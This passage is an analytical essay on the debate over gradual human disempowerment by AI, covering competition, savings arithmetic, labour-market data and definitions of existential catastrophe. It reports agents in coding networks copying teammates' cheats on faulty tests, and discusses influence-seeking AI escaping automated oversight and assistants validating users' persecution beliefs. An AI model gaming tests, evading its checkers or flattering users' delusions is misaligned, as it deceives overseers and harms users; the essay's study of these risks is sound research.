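Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheat in each network. The share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

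These results support Critch's point that tests of a single agent can miss what the same agent will do in a group. Nobody changed the models or gave them new goals. But the agents were breaking an explicit rule, so Christiano could fairly say that they were misaligned all along and that working alone had hidden it. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, also resisted completely. In 84 cases it saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, and it reported the faulty test every time. At least in this setting, a better individual agent was enough to resist the group's influence.

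That may not hold elsewhere. Hu and colleagues, whom Vaid cites, found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The effect of cheating teammates was also limited. All 3,055 agents in the large networks followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat again later in the same conversation (70%, against 32% of those that had not), but the difference nearly vanished when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

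The experiments on warnings bear on the argument about honest advisers. When the record contained one cheat and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest teammate cut this to 12, and a second cut it to 2. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Critch would expect roughly the same of a board that has already told its AI to go faster, with warnings working less well after the decision than before it. However, these agents were programs solving coding problems, so the results may not apply to presidents who have just learned that they are going to die.

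The study also leaves out most of what the 2021 dispute is about. Its agents had no owners with conflicting interests, and no rival companies stood to gain if an agent was slow. Every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat himself. The results are weak evidence about agents that stay loyal to their owners and harm them only through their combined effects.

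### What would settle the dispute

To settle this, the two sides would first have to agree on how to judge whether a system is aligned without knowing the outcome. Christiano counts an AI as misaligned if it knowingly lets its owners die, so under his definition an extinction that the AI foresaw can never be a counterexample to the claim that aligned AI would prevent extinction. Critch, conversely, can describe even a treacherous system as almost aligned if any shortfall counts as a small departure from good alignment.

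With a standard fixed in advance, researchers could run an experiment that has not yet been done. They could take agents that pass the test both alone and among cheats, give each a different owner, and let them compete in a simulated market that depends on something all the owners need, such as clean water. They could then vary the agents and the strength of the competition separately. Critch would expect loyal agents to still ruin the water when competition is strong. Kosoy and Christiano would expect them to warn their owners and negotiate a limit. Researchers could also let the owners decide how often to review their agents' decisions, then measure how much owners lose by reviewing and whether they stop when their rivals do.

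Companies that already delegate decisions to AI can provide some evidence of how real boards and governments respond to a warning, which a simulation cannot show. The evidence would favour Critch if these companies cut back human review whenever a competitor did, despite clear warnings from their own systems, and if attempts to agree on a common standard kept failing. It would favour Shulman if such warnings led to lasting rules. The most useful cases would be those where the people warned could lose influence but not their lives or their money, because the critics' argument is weakest there.

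## Is competition strong enough to override what people want?

Every account of slow failure relies to some extent on competition putting those who hold on to human values or human control at a disadvantage. Bostrom's hobbyists fall behind because they spend resources on things that bring no return, and Critch's boards stop reviewing decisions to keep up with their rivals. Kulveit and colleagues made the boldest claim, that decision-makers at every level will face pressure to reduce human involvement and that those who resist will eventually lose out to those who don't. Whether competition overrides what people want depends largely on the size of this disadvantage, which Christiano tried to quantify in his 2021 exchange with Critch.

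### Saving 95% in a world that saves 99%

Christiano imagined someone who saves 95% of their income while the average is 99%. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, this person's share of the world would have fallen by about half. He concluded that those who want resources only to get more resources win, but very slowly.

The exact figure depends on how one does the sum. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to saving, everyone else's wealth grows 10,000-fold while this person's grows by a factor of

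10,000^(95/99) ≈ 6,900,

which leaves them with 69% of their original share. A cruder method takes the loss once per doubling. The economy has to double about 13.3 times to grow 10,000-fold, and

(95/99)^13.3 ≈ 0.58,

so 58% of the share is left. It would take about 17 such losses to reach Christiano's half. Both methods give a smaller loss than his, which helps his argument. And even by his own figure, the person ends up 5,000 times richer.

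But the result changes quickly if the growth gap is wider. The table uses the first method to show what is left after the rest of the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

| Reduction in growth rate | Own growth | Share left |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (saving 95% against 99%) | 6,900-fold | 69% |
| 10% | 4,000-fold | 40% |
| 25% | 1,000-fold | 10% |
| 50% | 100-fold | 1% |
| 90% | 2.5-fold | 0.03% |

Competition is therefore weak if acting on human values reduces growth by a few per cent, and overwhelming if it cuts growth in half. Christiano's example is about spending. In Critch's, company boards lose time, and a company whose directors take a day to approve a deal that a rival closes in a minute could easily lose more than 4% of its growth. But Christiano did not think an aligned company would have to fall behind like this, so for him the growth lost to human control depends largely on how well one-to-one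 alignment works.

Whether the loss of share happens "slowly" depends on how fast the economy grows, because the calculation measures growth and not time. At 3% a year, an economy takes about 310 years to grow 10,000-fold. If AI made it double every year, the same growth and the same loss of share would take a little over 13 years.

### Why human values might be cheap

Christiano thought that people would need to consume very little to stay safe and keep their present quality of life. He also cited Shulman's argument that preserving human values would reduce efficiency very little, even over cosmic time.

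A simple calculation shows how the cost could stay small for so long. Suppose a community spends a fixed amount each year, equal to 5% of its initial income, and saves the rest, while everyone else saves everything. As the community gets richer, it spends a smaller part of its income. Its share of the world's wealth falls towards 95% of its original share but never below that. The result is the same as if the community had set aside 5% of its wealth at the start to pay its living costs forever, and had reinvested everything it earned on the remainder.

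This works only if the price of what people need does not rise much. Kulveit and colleagues expected that AI might use land, energy and raw materials more efficiently than people do, which would create pressure to move those resources away from human uses. If the community's living costs rose as fast as the whole economy, its share would fall to 54% after 10,000-fold growth and to nothing after growth of about 485 million-fold. Even a small cost could therefore eventually ruin people if they have to bid against machines for farmland. People who already own enough farmland and power stations would be much safer than those who have to rent them.

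Christiano also noted that taxes usually transfer far more from high savers to low savers than the amounts in his example. Countries with low taxes might gradually win out, but he thought this would happen even more slowly, and that wars typically redistribute wealth much faster than either process. He was more worried about insecure property rights, a race for space, and war between blocs that save at different rates. Critch said he shared these fears and that harm from competition was central to his view. They disagreed about whether competition could do lasting damage without a war.

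### Critch's two cultures

Critch accepted that supporting humans takes few resources in the long run, but he worried about the early period, when several powers are developing transformative AI at once. He thought short-sighted groups interested only in power could quickly gain a lead then, before anyone had agreed on how to restrain them.

He illustrated this with two cultures, A and B, which both want to preserve human values. The story runs as follows.

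1. A subculture grows up inside A that cares more about efficient business than about human values. The change is subtle enough that the leaders of A and B see no need to meet and regulate it.
2. The subculture comes to dominate public discussion in A. It develops fully automated companies, which make A faster and more productive than B.
3. A begins to dominate B, or at least to threaten it. By now A's leaders have too little power left to suppress the subculture.
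4. B responds by letting a similar subculture grow at home.
5. The people who gain power in both places do not care about preserving humanity, and eventually they lose control of their own existence too.

Critch said that each advantage would be too small to attract regulators but that together they would not be small. In a hypothetical example, A's and B's economies start out the same size, and A's grows by 30% a year while B's grows by 20%. A gains only about 8% on B in any one year, but after 20 years B's economy is a fifth the size of A's.

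However, the example assumes the advantage that Critch needed to explain. Christiano asked why people who love power for its own sake should do better than people who care about human flourishing and invest just as hard to gain influence. Critch replied that the easiest way for B to invest in influence might be to copy the subculture's methods or put money into its companies, which would spread them further. He also cited Wei Dai's suggestion that groups with uniform values may outcompete groups with mixed values because they coordinate more easily. Production-minded companies in both cultures could then cooperate with one another better than the cultures could.

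Christiano doubted that competition was strong enough to override what people want, and gave the example of widget makers in the United States and China. American firms that freely shared their knowledge with Chinese firms would do worse than those that sold it for as much as they could get. The surviving firms would therefore be those that charged a good price, which would also benefit the United States. He saw no reason for the two widget industries to unite against the people they worked for. Critch answered that two monopolies might well agree to charge each other less if both gained by it. He thought that the parts of a company that became good at such deals would tend to be fast and simple, and less attached to human survival than the company as a whole.

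Christiano's objection seriously weakens the idea of a worldwide alliance of producers, because competition between firms ought to break it up. It is less effective against the fourth step of Critch's story, because B can copy A's methods out of fear, without the two subcultures cooperating. But copying only explains how the methods spread, and Christiano's question about why they had an advantage in the first place went largely unanswered. One possible reason is that human approval is slow, which would bring the dispute back to how much of a competitive disadvantage human control is.

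### Could a few great powers stop the race?

Critch put the chance of a race between cultures that ends in extinction at 10% or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3% or less. He gave both figures as prices at which he would bet. He said they were well below what he would have said three years earlier, because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss bad outcomes and governments were putting more pressure on the technology industry. The figures are personal judgements, and he did not derive them from the story of the two cultures.

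Shulman agreed that a disaster might well involve software from more than one company or country. But he thought one possible cause was a single party releasing badly aligned AI that got ahead because nobody had done the work needed to make it safe. Such a disaster might look like Critch's race, but Shulman would say better alignment could have prevented it. So the 10% estimate does not by itself show that competition is strong enough to defeat people whose AI serves them well.

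Shulman's main reply was that a handful of powers could bargain their way out of the competition, much as they have avoided nuclear war. If the United States acted with its NATO allies and Japan, whose combined economy was more than $40 trillion, that bloc and China would account for about two-fifths of the world economy. He said that their share of AI and computing was even greater, and that they had legal and physical power over the companies involved. He expected each government's AI advisers to help it detect and suppress any attempt by an AI company to overthrow it.

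Another participant supported the comparison with nuclear weapons. The superpowers did not use them in every war where they might have given a temporary advantage, and many near misses passed without escalating, which suggests a strong pressure away from the worst outcome. This is some evidence of restraint, but Bostrom's warning about observers applies here too. If a near miss had ended civilisation, nobody would be left to count it, so survivors can only ever count the ones that did not.

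A nuclear explosion is impossible to miss, and leaders know in advance to avoid it, but no equivalent event marks the point where people have handed over too many decisions. In Critch's story, the leaders never meet because no single change seems to require it.

### Would people notice and resist?

Kulveit and colleagues raised this question themselves and answered, "Not necessarily." Apparent prosperity could hide the loss, and companies could use their wealth to undo in one system what people had achieved in another.

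This answer shows how resistance could fail, but not that it usually would. The paper's list of reasons for companies to prefer AI to people includes minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions. Governments imposed all of these costs on employers, most of whom would have liked to avoid them. In those cases, political pressure overcame competitive pressure, and because the rules covered whole countries, no employer fell behind a domestic rival by complying. Kulveit and his co-authors could reply that employers and governments needed workers then. That may be right, but then the argument depends on institutions ceasing to need people as well as on competition.

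In *economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (March 2026), Richard Ngo, who had criticised Christiano's 2019 story, suggested why people might fail to resist until it was too late. He used "autonomy" to mean roughly the ability to survive and pursue one's plans even when others are hostile. He argued that people tend to trade away more autonomy than they realise, because the short-term benefits of efficiency are easy to see and count while the long-term benefits of autonomy are not.

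Ngo gives the example of free trade. American companies moved production abroad because it was cheaper, until, in his account, even most US military supply chains depended on Chinese production. The savings showed up in prices, but the loss of independence would matter mainly in a pandemic or a war. Ngo acknowledged the counterargument that trade gives both sides more to lose from war, but he thought the United States had come to depend more on China, industrially and militarily, than China did on the United States.

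Ngo named Christiano and Shulman among the influential people who often use economic abstractions to forecast AI's effects. He did not discuss the savings example, but his distinction between marginal costs and worst cases applies to it. Economists usually ask what one more unit of something costs, but he argued that political power depends more on what would happen if relations broke down. A ruler who occasionally executes people for disloyalty can make everyone else police their neighbours, so a few executions affect millions of ordinary decisions. Similarly, someone could keep 69% of their share of the world's wealth and still be at the mercy of whoever runs the power grid. Christiano's calculation of how slowly that share would shrink does not cover whether the person could keep it in a conflict.

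Some of Ngo's other examples count against the idea that competition overrides everything. He wrote that homeowners, churches, universities and groups such as the Amish have partly protected themselves from commercial pressure, and that they have a disproportionate influence on society. A community that owns its building can run it as a meeting place without earning much from it, but this depends on strong property rights. Ngo feared that even an efficient tax on the value of land could force such a community to move, because it would owe as much as a business using the same site.

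He admitted that people who think mainly in economic terms had made some very good predictions, including the spread of AI through society and the enormous investment in it. He considered whether economic forces matter more in the short term, while institutions are fairly stable, and political forces matter more in the longer term, especially once AI can wield political power. If so, Christiano's calculation may be most reliable before the period that worries Critch.

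### Evidence from the job market

The most direct evidence on whether AI is displacing people comes from employment records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied payroll data on millions of US workers up to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses. However, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed work. The gap had been 15% in data up to July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

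The 19% is a decline relative to less exposed occupations. Between November 2022 and June 2026, young people's employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others, and 0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81. The figure does not mean that one young worker in five lost a job. Employers seem to have cut young people's employment mainly by hiring fewer of them, not by dismissing more. The declines were mostly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where AI mainly helps workers.

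In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the paper, the three economists said they could not yet tell how much of the gap AI had caused. The gap remained when they excluded technology firms and computer occupations, or allowed for interest rates and remote work. But it shrank when they accounted for education, and it was larger in their sample than in national surveys. Some of the difference in trends also began before generative AI was widely used. Iscenko and Millet (2026) had criticised an earlier version of the study, arguing that young workers' difficulties were real but that the diagnosis was flawed.

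French data point in a similar direction. *Generative AI* (October 2026), a post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France (France's central bank), found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the fall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts were ending too, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

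Canadian figures are harder to reconcile with displacement by AI. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reported that Statistics Canada examined labour force surveys up to August 2026 and found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased departures. The hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI could more easily replace people. If AI were the main cause, the rate should have fallen more in the jobs it could more easily replace. Hiring in jobs that involve a lot of coding fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, when firms may have hired too many people. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, said that tariffs, immigration and rapid population growth made AI's effect hard to isolate.

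The Bank of Canada found that the estimated risk of unemployment in highly exposed occupations had risen since 2019, mainly because unemployed people were finding it harder to get such jobs. Workers already in them were leaving or losing them at about the same rate as workers elsewhere. Since the comparison begins well before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, generative AI may explain only part of the rise.

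If AI is behind the fall in hiring, employers are replacing people quietly. Workers who are dismissed can go to a union or a tribunal, but it is much harder to protest about a job that was never advertised. This would fit the fear that people may not notice in time. But it is still very far from the 2025 thesis, in which institutions no longer need human labour at all. The data show a gap for one age group in some occupations, with no comparable gap for experienced workers and no sign of it in overall employment.

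The studies also do not test whether competition is forcing employers to use AI. Companies might use it because it saves money or because managers find it interesting, even if they could survive without it. Genre and Parpais provide limited evidence on this from a survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026. Two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI, mostly in support functions. Over the next three years, firms expected higher productivity and a moderately negative effect on employment, but no significant fall in their selling prices. In Critch's Production Web, by contrast, competition makes goods very cheap. Firms that expect to save money without cutting prices much either think the savings will be modest or do not feel much pressure to pass them on.

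### Evidence from conversations with AI

People can also give up influence by letting AI make up their minds for them. *Who's in Charge?*, which shares two authors with the 2025 paper, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the AI assistant Claude. Anthropic, which makes Claude, defined severe disempowerment as a role for AI so extensive that it fundamentally compromises a person's judgement. The potential for this appeared in roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 conversations, depending on the subject. In a sample of that size, this would be 150 to 1,500 conversations.

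Potentially disempowering conversations were more common when people talked about relationships or how to live, and they became more common over time. In some, Claude wrote a personal message that the user then seemed to send word for word. In others, it confirmed people's beliefs that they were being persecuted, or gave definite moral verdicts on someone who was not there to reply. Anthropic said these conversations most often involved people who repeatedly asked for guidance on personal and emotional decisions.

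Users also gave these conversations higher approval ratings. This may matter more for competition than the low overall rate. Suppose one company's assistant asks a user to think again before sending an angry letter to her sister, while another company's assistant simply writes it. If users prefer the second, the first company loses customers by protecting their judgement. The ratings suggest that this pressure could exist, but they do not show that anyone changed assistants because of it or that a company weakened its safeguards in response.

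The study has other limits as evidence for the 2025 thesis. It measured the potential for disempowerment, not how people's lives went afterwards. Most of its examples are about private life and don't involve an institution that has stopped needing people. Someone who lets an assistant write to her sister still has a job and a vote. A rising trend in these conversations would therefore support the argument about culture more than the arguments about the economy or the state.

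### Measuring the penalty

To test the premise directly, researchers would need to measure how much growth people lose by staying in control. They could follow similar companies in the same industry for several years as AI improves, comparing those that require human approval for major decisions with those that don't. Companies that choose to keep people in charge may differ in other ways, so a better test would compare firms that are legally required to do so with firms that aren't. A steady difference of around 4% in growth rates would support Christiano. A difference of 25% or more that widened with each generation of AI would support Critch, especially if customers and investors moved to the faster firms.

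Labour's share of national income would be the most informative figure for the wider claim about displacement. A lasting fall in many countries at once, while output kept growing, would be much stronger evidence than a hiring gap among 22-year-olds. Displacement would also have to affect experienced workers, who would have to be failing to find other work at similar pay.

Even then, people might not lose political influence when they lose their wages. If the 2025 argument is right, governments should become less responsive to voters where labour's share of income fell furthest, and taxes on AI profits should fail or be short-lived. If several countries taxed those profits heavily for a decade, spent the money on their citizens and still kept their industries, competition would look much weaker than the argument requires.

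## Is a slow loss of influence an existential catastrophe?

Even if competition pushes people out of power, the result may not be an existential catastrophe. Under Bostrom's 2002 definition of a whimper, the things we value have to disappear completely or survive "to only a minuscule degree of what could have been achieved", and the loss has to be irrevocable.

### How much has to be lost

Bostrom gave no figure for "minuscule", and the later accounts mostly describe lost influence, not lost value. A simple formula connects the two. Suppose people end up directing a share s of all the resources within reach, and AI systems direct the rest. Let v be the value of what the AI systems do with a given amount of resources, compared with what people would have done with it. If value grows in proportion to resources, the future achieves

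s + (1 − s)v

of what was possible. If people keep 1% and the machines do nothing worthwhile, the result is 1%, which most people would probably call minuscule. If the machines' activities are half as valuable as ours would have been, the result is just over 50%. If those activities involve great suffering, v is negative and the future could be worse than an empty universe. Christiano, Critch and Kulveit's group explain at length why s would fall, but they have much less to say about v.

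The formula also assumes that twice the resources produce twice the value, which many people would reject. Suppose instead that value grows with the logarithm of resources, that there are 10^20 stars within reach, and that people keep 1% of them, or 10^18. They would then achieve 18/20, or 90%, of the possible value. Whether the loss is almost total or modest therefore depends on how value grows with resources, which research on AI cannot settle.

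| Outcome | Does it clear the 2002 bar? |
|---|---|
| Machines outlive humanity (Critch) | Yes, unless what the machines do is worth a great deal |
| People survive in permanent destitution | Yes, with the same exception |
| People live well on 1% of the resources (one of Clarke's possibilities) | Only if the other 99% matters a lot and the machines waste it |
| Human values are one weak force among many (Christiano) | Unclear, since "weak" could mean a tenth or a millionth |
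| People live well under proxies that capture much of what they value (also Clarke's) | Probably not |

Definitions based on expected value, which Greaves discusses, can give a different answer from Bostrom's. Suppose that people have a 60% chance of a wonderful future while they are in control and a 6% chance once they have lost control. The expected value of the future has fallen by 90%, so such a definition could count the loss of control itself as the catastrophe, even if the machines then happened to build something wonderful. Under Bostrom's definition, no existential catastrophe would have occurred in that case.

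Calling a slow decline a catastrophe also requires saying when the catastrophe happens. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a 2020 forum post, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on climate change, where people's actions now might make a disaster unavoidable long before it arrives. Ord dates the catastrophe to the point of no return. By that rule, humanity could suffer an existential catastrophe while incomes are rising and almost everyone is content.

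### The 2024 objection

*What failure looks like is not an existential risk* (2024), a LessWrong post, puts the chance that either part of Christiano's story leads to an existential event below 0.1%. It counts both human extinction and a collapse or dystopia that lasts for billions of years as existential events.

The author thought AI systems that fail in random, uncoordinated ways could not do that much damage. Some tribes in the Amazon and on remote islands need nothing from the rest of the world. Billions of other people have little to do with AI, and older technology could keep farms and transport going. Civilisation recovered from the fall of Rome in roughly a thousand years. A permanent dystopia seemed just as unlikely, because it would require systems that work well and a lot of coordination.

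The argument assumes that no AI system can take over by itself, that each runs only a small part of the world (probably under 1%), that the systems' goals differ, and that organisations adopt them years apart. A bad system can then do only limited harm before people replace it with a better one. If a company's AI used too much oxygen, the author expected a public outcry, lawsuits and new rules in plenty of time to stop it. (The oxygen example comes from Critch's Production Web; Christiano's post does not mention it.) For this threat, the author therefore favoured ordinary regulation of how people use AI, like the EU's AI Act, over alignment research.

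Even if the argument were right, the title would be wrong in Bostrom's terms, because a threat with a probability of 0.1% is still an existential risk. He counted the first atomic bomb test as one because there was some concern at the time that it might ignite the atmosphere, although physicists now know that this was impossible.

The larger difficulty is that most of the evidence concerns extinction, and humanity could lose nearly all its potential without going extinct. A tribe in the Amazon, for example, could survive indefinitely while a machine economy used up the rest of the planet and then the stars. A bad state can also be permanent without coordination. In Bostrom's evolutionary argument, competition keeps it in place because anyone who tries to live differently falls behind.

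The point about Rome is better, though Bostrom was less confident about recovery. He noted that a society starting again might find the most accessible coal, oil and minerals already gone. He also thought rebuilding would be easier if plenty of technical knowledge survived.

### What the replies changed

One commenter answered that protests about oxygen would work only early on, while people still controlled the media and the government. Later, AI systems with different goals would settle such questions among themselves, and human complaints would matter only if some of those systems cared about them. Another commenter put the chance of extinction at around 90% and compared people to chimpanzees, which humans have nearly wiped out without planning to.

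A third commenter doubted that the systems would fail to coordinate, arguing that training rewards cooperation and that even an American advertising system and a Chinese military system might find something to trade. The author agreed that the systems would cooperate when it suited them, but expected many of them to side with people against any group that tried to take over.

After reading the comments, the author accepted that Christiano, or at least most of his readers, had more powerful AI in mind. The author still thought an existential outcome unlikely, but was less confident about setting an upper limit. The revised argument depends on a balance of power. A company run by an AI chief executive would face an AI journalist whose job is to expose it and an AI policymaker whose job is to restrain it.

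This argument is stronger than the original because it allows for very capable machines. But it requires the journalist to care about the truth, while the systems in Part I of Christiano's story pursue something easier to measure, such as readership. A balance among the powerful also doesn't always protect the weak. In 1884 and 1885, European governments that distrusted one another met in Berlin and agreed on rules for claiming African territory, without any African representatives present.

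Another exchange was about the threshold for an existential catastrophe. A commenter said the post had overlooked a society that stays worse than it could be because people no longer have the power to change it. The author replied that this would turn everything wrong with the world into an existential risk. That is a fair objection to counting every shortfall, but Bostrom's definition excludes small ones by requiring a permanent and drastic loss. The commenter then narrowed the claim to suffering on an astronomical scale, which would meet almost any threshold.

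### Christiano's concession

Christiano expected "genuine ambiguity and uncertainty" among intellectual elites about whether the world he described in *What failure looks like* was good or bad.

Christiano was describing the period in which control is slipping away and people really are getting richer, not the final state. The final state could still be terrible even if well-informed people can't tell during that period. This ambiguity also weakens the 2024 objection, because regulators who learn by trial and error have to recognise an error when they see one. The post's example was Dutch secondary schools, which have banned smartphones during lessons. A teacher can see that a pupil is distracted, but it would be much harder to see that a legislature had stopped responding to voters if AI systems were also writing the reports on how well it was doing.

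Some readers have pictured a much bleaker outcome. *What Failure Looks Like: Distilling the Discussion* (2020), a summary of Christiano's post and the comments on it, describes a society with excellent figures for crime, life satisfaction and economic growth, even though crime continues, nobody builds anything new and people are miserable. If it lasts, this outcome more easily meets Bostrom's standard for an existential catastrophe, but it is less believable. People can't check national crime figures themselves, but they would know they were unhappy, so the systems would have to manipulate what people feel and remember as well as the statistics.

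### From lost influence to extinction

Kulveit and his co-authors called gradual disempowerment existential for two reasons. First, a permanent loss of influence is an irrecoverable loss of potential, even if people live in comfort. Second, people who can no longer command resources or affect events may be unable to stay alive.

Bostrom's paper gives the argument from lost potential some support. He counted a harm as terminal if it irreversibly reduced people's potential "to live the sort of life they aspire to", and one of his examples of a terminal harm to a whole people was permanent enslavement, which its victims may survive. Under that test, rule by even very kind machines would be a terminal harm to people who aspire to govern themselves, though it might not be to people who mainly want long lives with their friends. The argument therefore works for those who think self-government is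 a large part of a good future, but everyone else needs a further reason to think that the machines would waste what they control.

Disempowerment would lead to extinction only if someone powerful wanted the land or energy that people live on and nobody powerful was willing to protect them. Kulveit's group compared people in the extreme case to "cattle in an industrial farm", a phrase that *Why do we need social singularity?* quotes. The comparison is horrible, but it does not imply extinction, since there are more than a billion cattle because humans have a use for them. A machine economy would have little use for people, so chimpanzees are probably a better guide. They have lost most of their habitat and survive partly because some humans chose to protect them.

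A little concern for people might be enough to protect them. If a machine economy grew to a million times the size of today's, it could keep everyone at today's standard of living with about a millionth of its output, as long as the things people need did not become much more expensive. But the protection has to last. If there were a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that it ended for good and people died out, they would have a 99% chance of surviving a century, a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 years, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 100,000 years.

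People who run their own affairs also face risks every year, but they can work to reduce them, while disempowered people depend on someone else to do it. Assuming that the yearly risk stays constant is also a strong assumption, because protection that has lasted a thousand years may be more secure than it was at the start. The inference from disempowerment to extinction is therefore fairly plausible over very long periods, but disempowerment gives much less reason to expect extinction within a lifetime.

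### Slow erosion and sudden endings

Whether people could still recover depends partly on whether the loss of influence stays gradual. Christiano wrote that the world of Part I could end in a "rapid phase transition" if influence-seeking systems became entrenched.

He used the term "immune systems" for attempts to find and suppress influence-seeking systems. These attempts work only while the people or programs doing the checking understand something that the influence-seeking systems do not. If AI becomes more sophisticated than people, people have to automate the checking, and the automated checkers may begin to seek influence too. People gradually lose the ability to recover from a widespread failure, but the systems' incentives change abruptly once that ability is gone.

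The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh proposed an accumulative hypothesis, in which AI could lead to a sudden catastrophe even if no machines seek influence. Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences summarises it in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). Kasirzadeh contrasts it with "decisive" accounts, in which one abrupt event causes the catastrophe. In the accumulative account, many less severe harms from AI gradually weaken a society's economic and political systems until it can no longer absorb a shock. The harms then converge and set off a chain of events that ends in irreversible collapse.

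Kasirzadeh calls her scenario the Perfect Storm MISTER. MISTER stands for manipulation by AI assistants, insecurity (including digital attacks and biological threats), surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

Harms that look small can make a sudden collapse more likely. Suppose a country has five independent safeguards against a financial panic, such as a trusted central bank and a reliable press, and each has a 90% chance of stopping one. All five fail together in one panic out of 100,000. If AI-made rumours and automated trading have ruined three of them, the remaining two fail together in one panic out of 100. That is a thousand times more often, but daily life looks the same until a panic comes.

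Accumulation and disempowerment lead to different worlds. In Kasirzadeh's account, institutions break down, whereas in Kulveit's 2025 argument they may work extremely well but no longer serve people. A collapse could also destroy the data centres and chip factories that AI needs, and the survivors would then matter to the economy again. The example of Rome is therefore a better objection to Kasirzadeh than to Kulveit. To show that the collapse is existential, one would have to explain why the survivors could never rebuild.

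### A society that reacts

Jedlička's main criticism of both accounts is that they leave out most of what people would do about AI. He called them technologically deterministic, meaning that technology develops by its own momentum and society largely has to adapt. Both use feedback, but in his view only the kind that makes the problem worse. Nobody in these scenarios organises well enough to slow the process or turn it back. He named several social mechanisms that could change its course:

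- Interpretation: people act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. A false rumour that a bank is failing can lead its customers to withdraw their money, and then the bank really does fail.
- Mobilisation and countermobilisation: people who lose their jobs or autonomy may form an anti-AI movement, while those whose income depends on AI organise to defend it.
- Path dependence and lock-in: early decisions become hard to reverse. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, for example, settled a dispute between railway companies over the width of their tracks.
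- Differences between political systems: the United States, the European Union and China have different laws and institutions, so AI will probably spread through them at different speeds and with different results.
- Attachment and reactance: some people form bonds with AI companions and come to its defence. Others feel that it threatens their freedom and resist it.

Jedlička's alternative separates two events that most writers treat as one. The technological singularity is a supposed threshold in AI development, such as the arrival of AGI or explosive growth in machine intelligence. The social singularity is a sudden break in how society behaves because people expect that threshold to arrive. Jedlička reserves the term for the point where people's reactions become strong enough to redirect how others develop, use or govern AI, so protests or regulatory delays do not count by themselves.

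The social break could therefore come before the technical one, and could even prevent it. It could also fail, with people ignoring the warnings and continuing to develop AI. Jedlička proposed that researchers describe AI futures as branching paths, some of which still end in disempowerment. He did not offer a forecast or a complete method for building scenarios.

Kulveit's group considered resistance and, as Jedlička acknowledged, expected AI-enhanced security forces to contain a revolt. His historical cases don't clearly support his argument. The Luddites broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, but both technologies spread anyway, and he conceded that the direct effects were often short-lived. He also noted that suppressing an uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades, which would make disempowerment harder to reverse.

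The emphasis on expectation is the most useful part of his proposal, because people who expect to lose their jobs can still strike effectively, while those who wait until AI has replaced them will have little to bargain with. The 2025 argument is weaker to the extent that people see the loss coming. Differences between countries weaken it less, because countries that limit AI still have to compete with countries that don't.

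A slow decline might also stay slow. Bostrom warned of a "Good-story bias", in which people overestimate the probability of scenarios that would make a good film. A revolt against the machines or a sudden collapse makes a better story than a century in which elections gradually matter less. This is a reason not to dismiss the slow scenario for being undramatic, though it is not evidence that the decline would stay slow.

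### Whether there is time for a slow failure

"Slow" also has a technical meaning in this debate. According to *Distilling the Discussion*, Christiano's story assumes a slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the recent rate, so even in a slow takeoff courts and parliaments would have to adapt much faster than usual.

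The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks AI could surpass top human experts at almost everything within a few years. If so, a system capable of taking over might exist before institutions had handed AI as much of their work as Christiano's story assumes. Laws that require human judges, doctors or officials could delay this handover by keeping people in their posts for years after machines had surpassed them.
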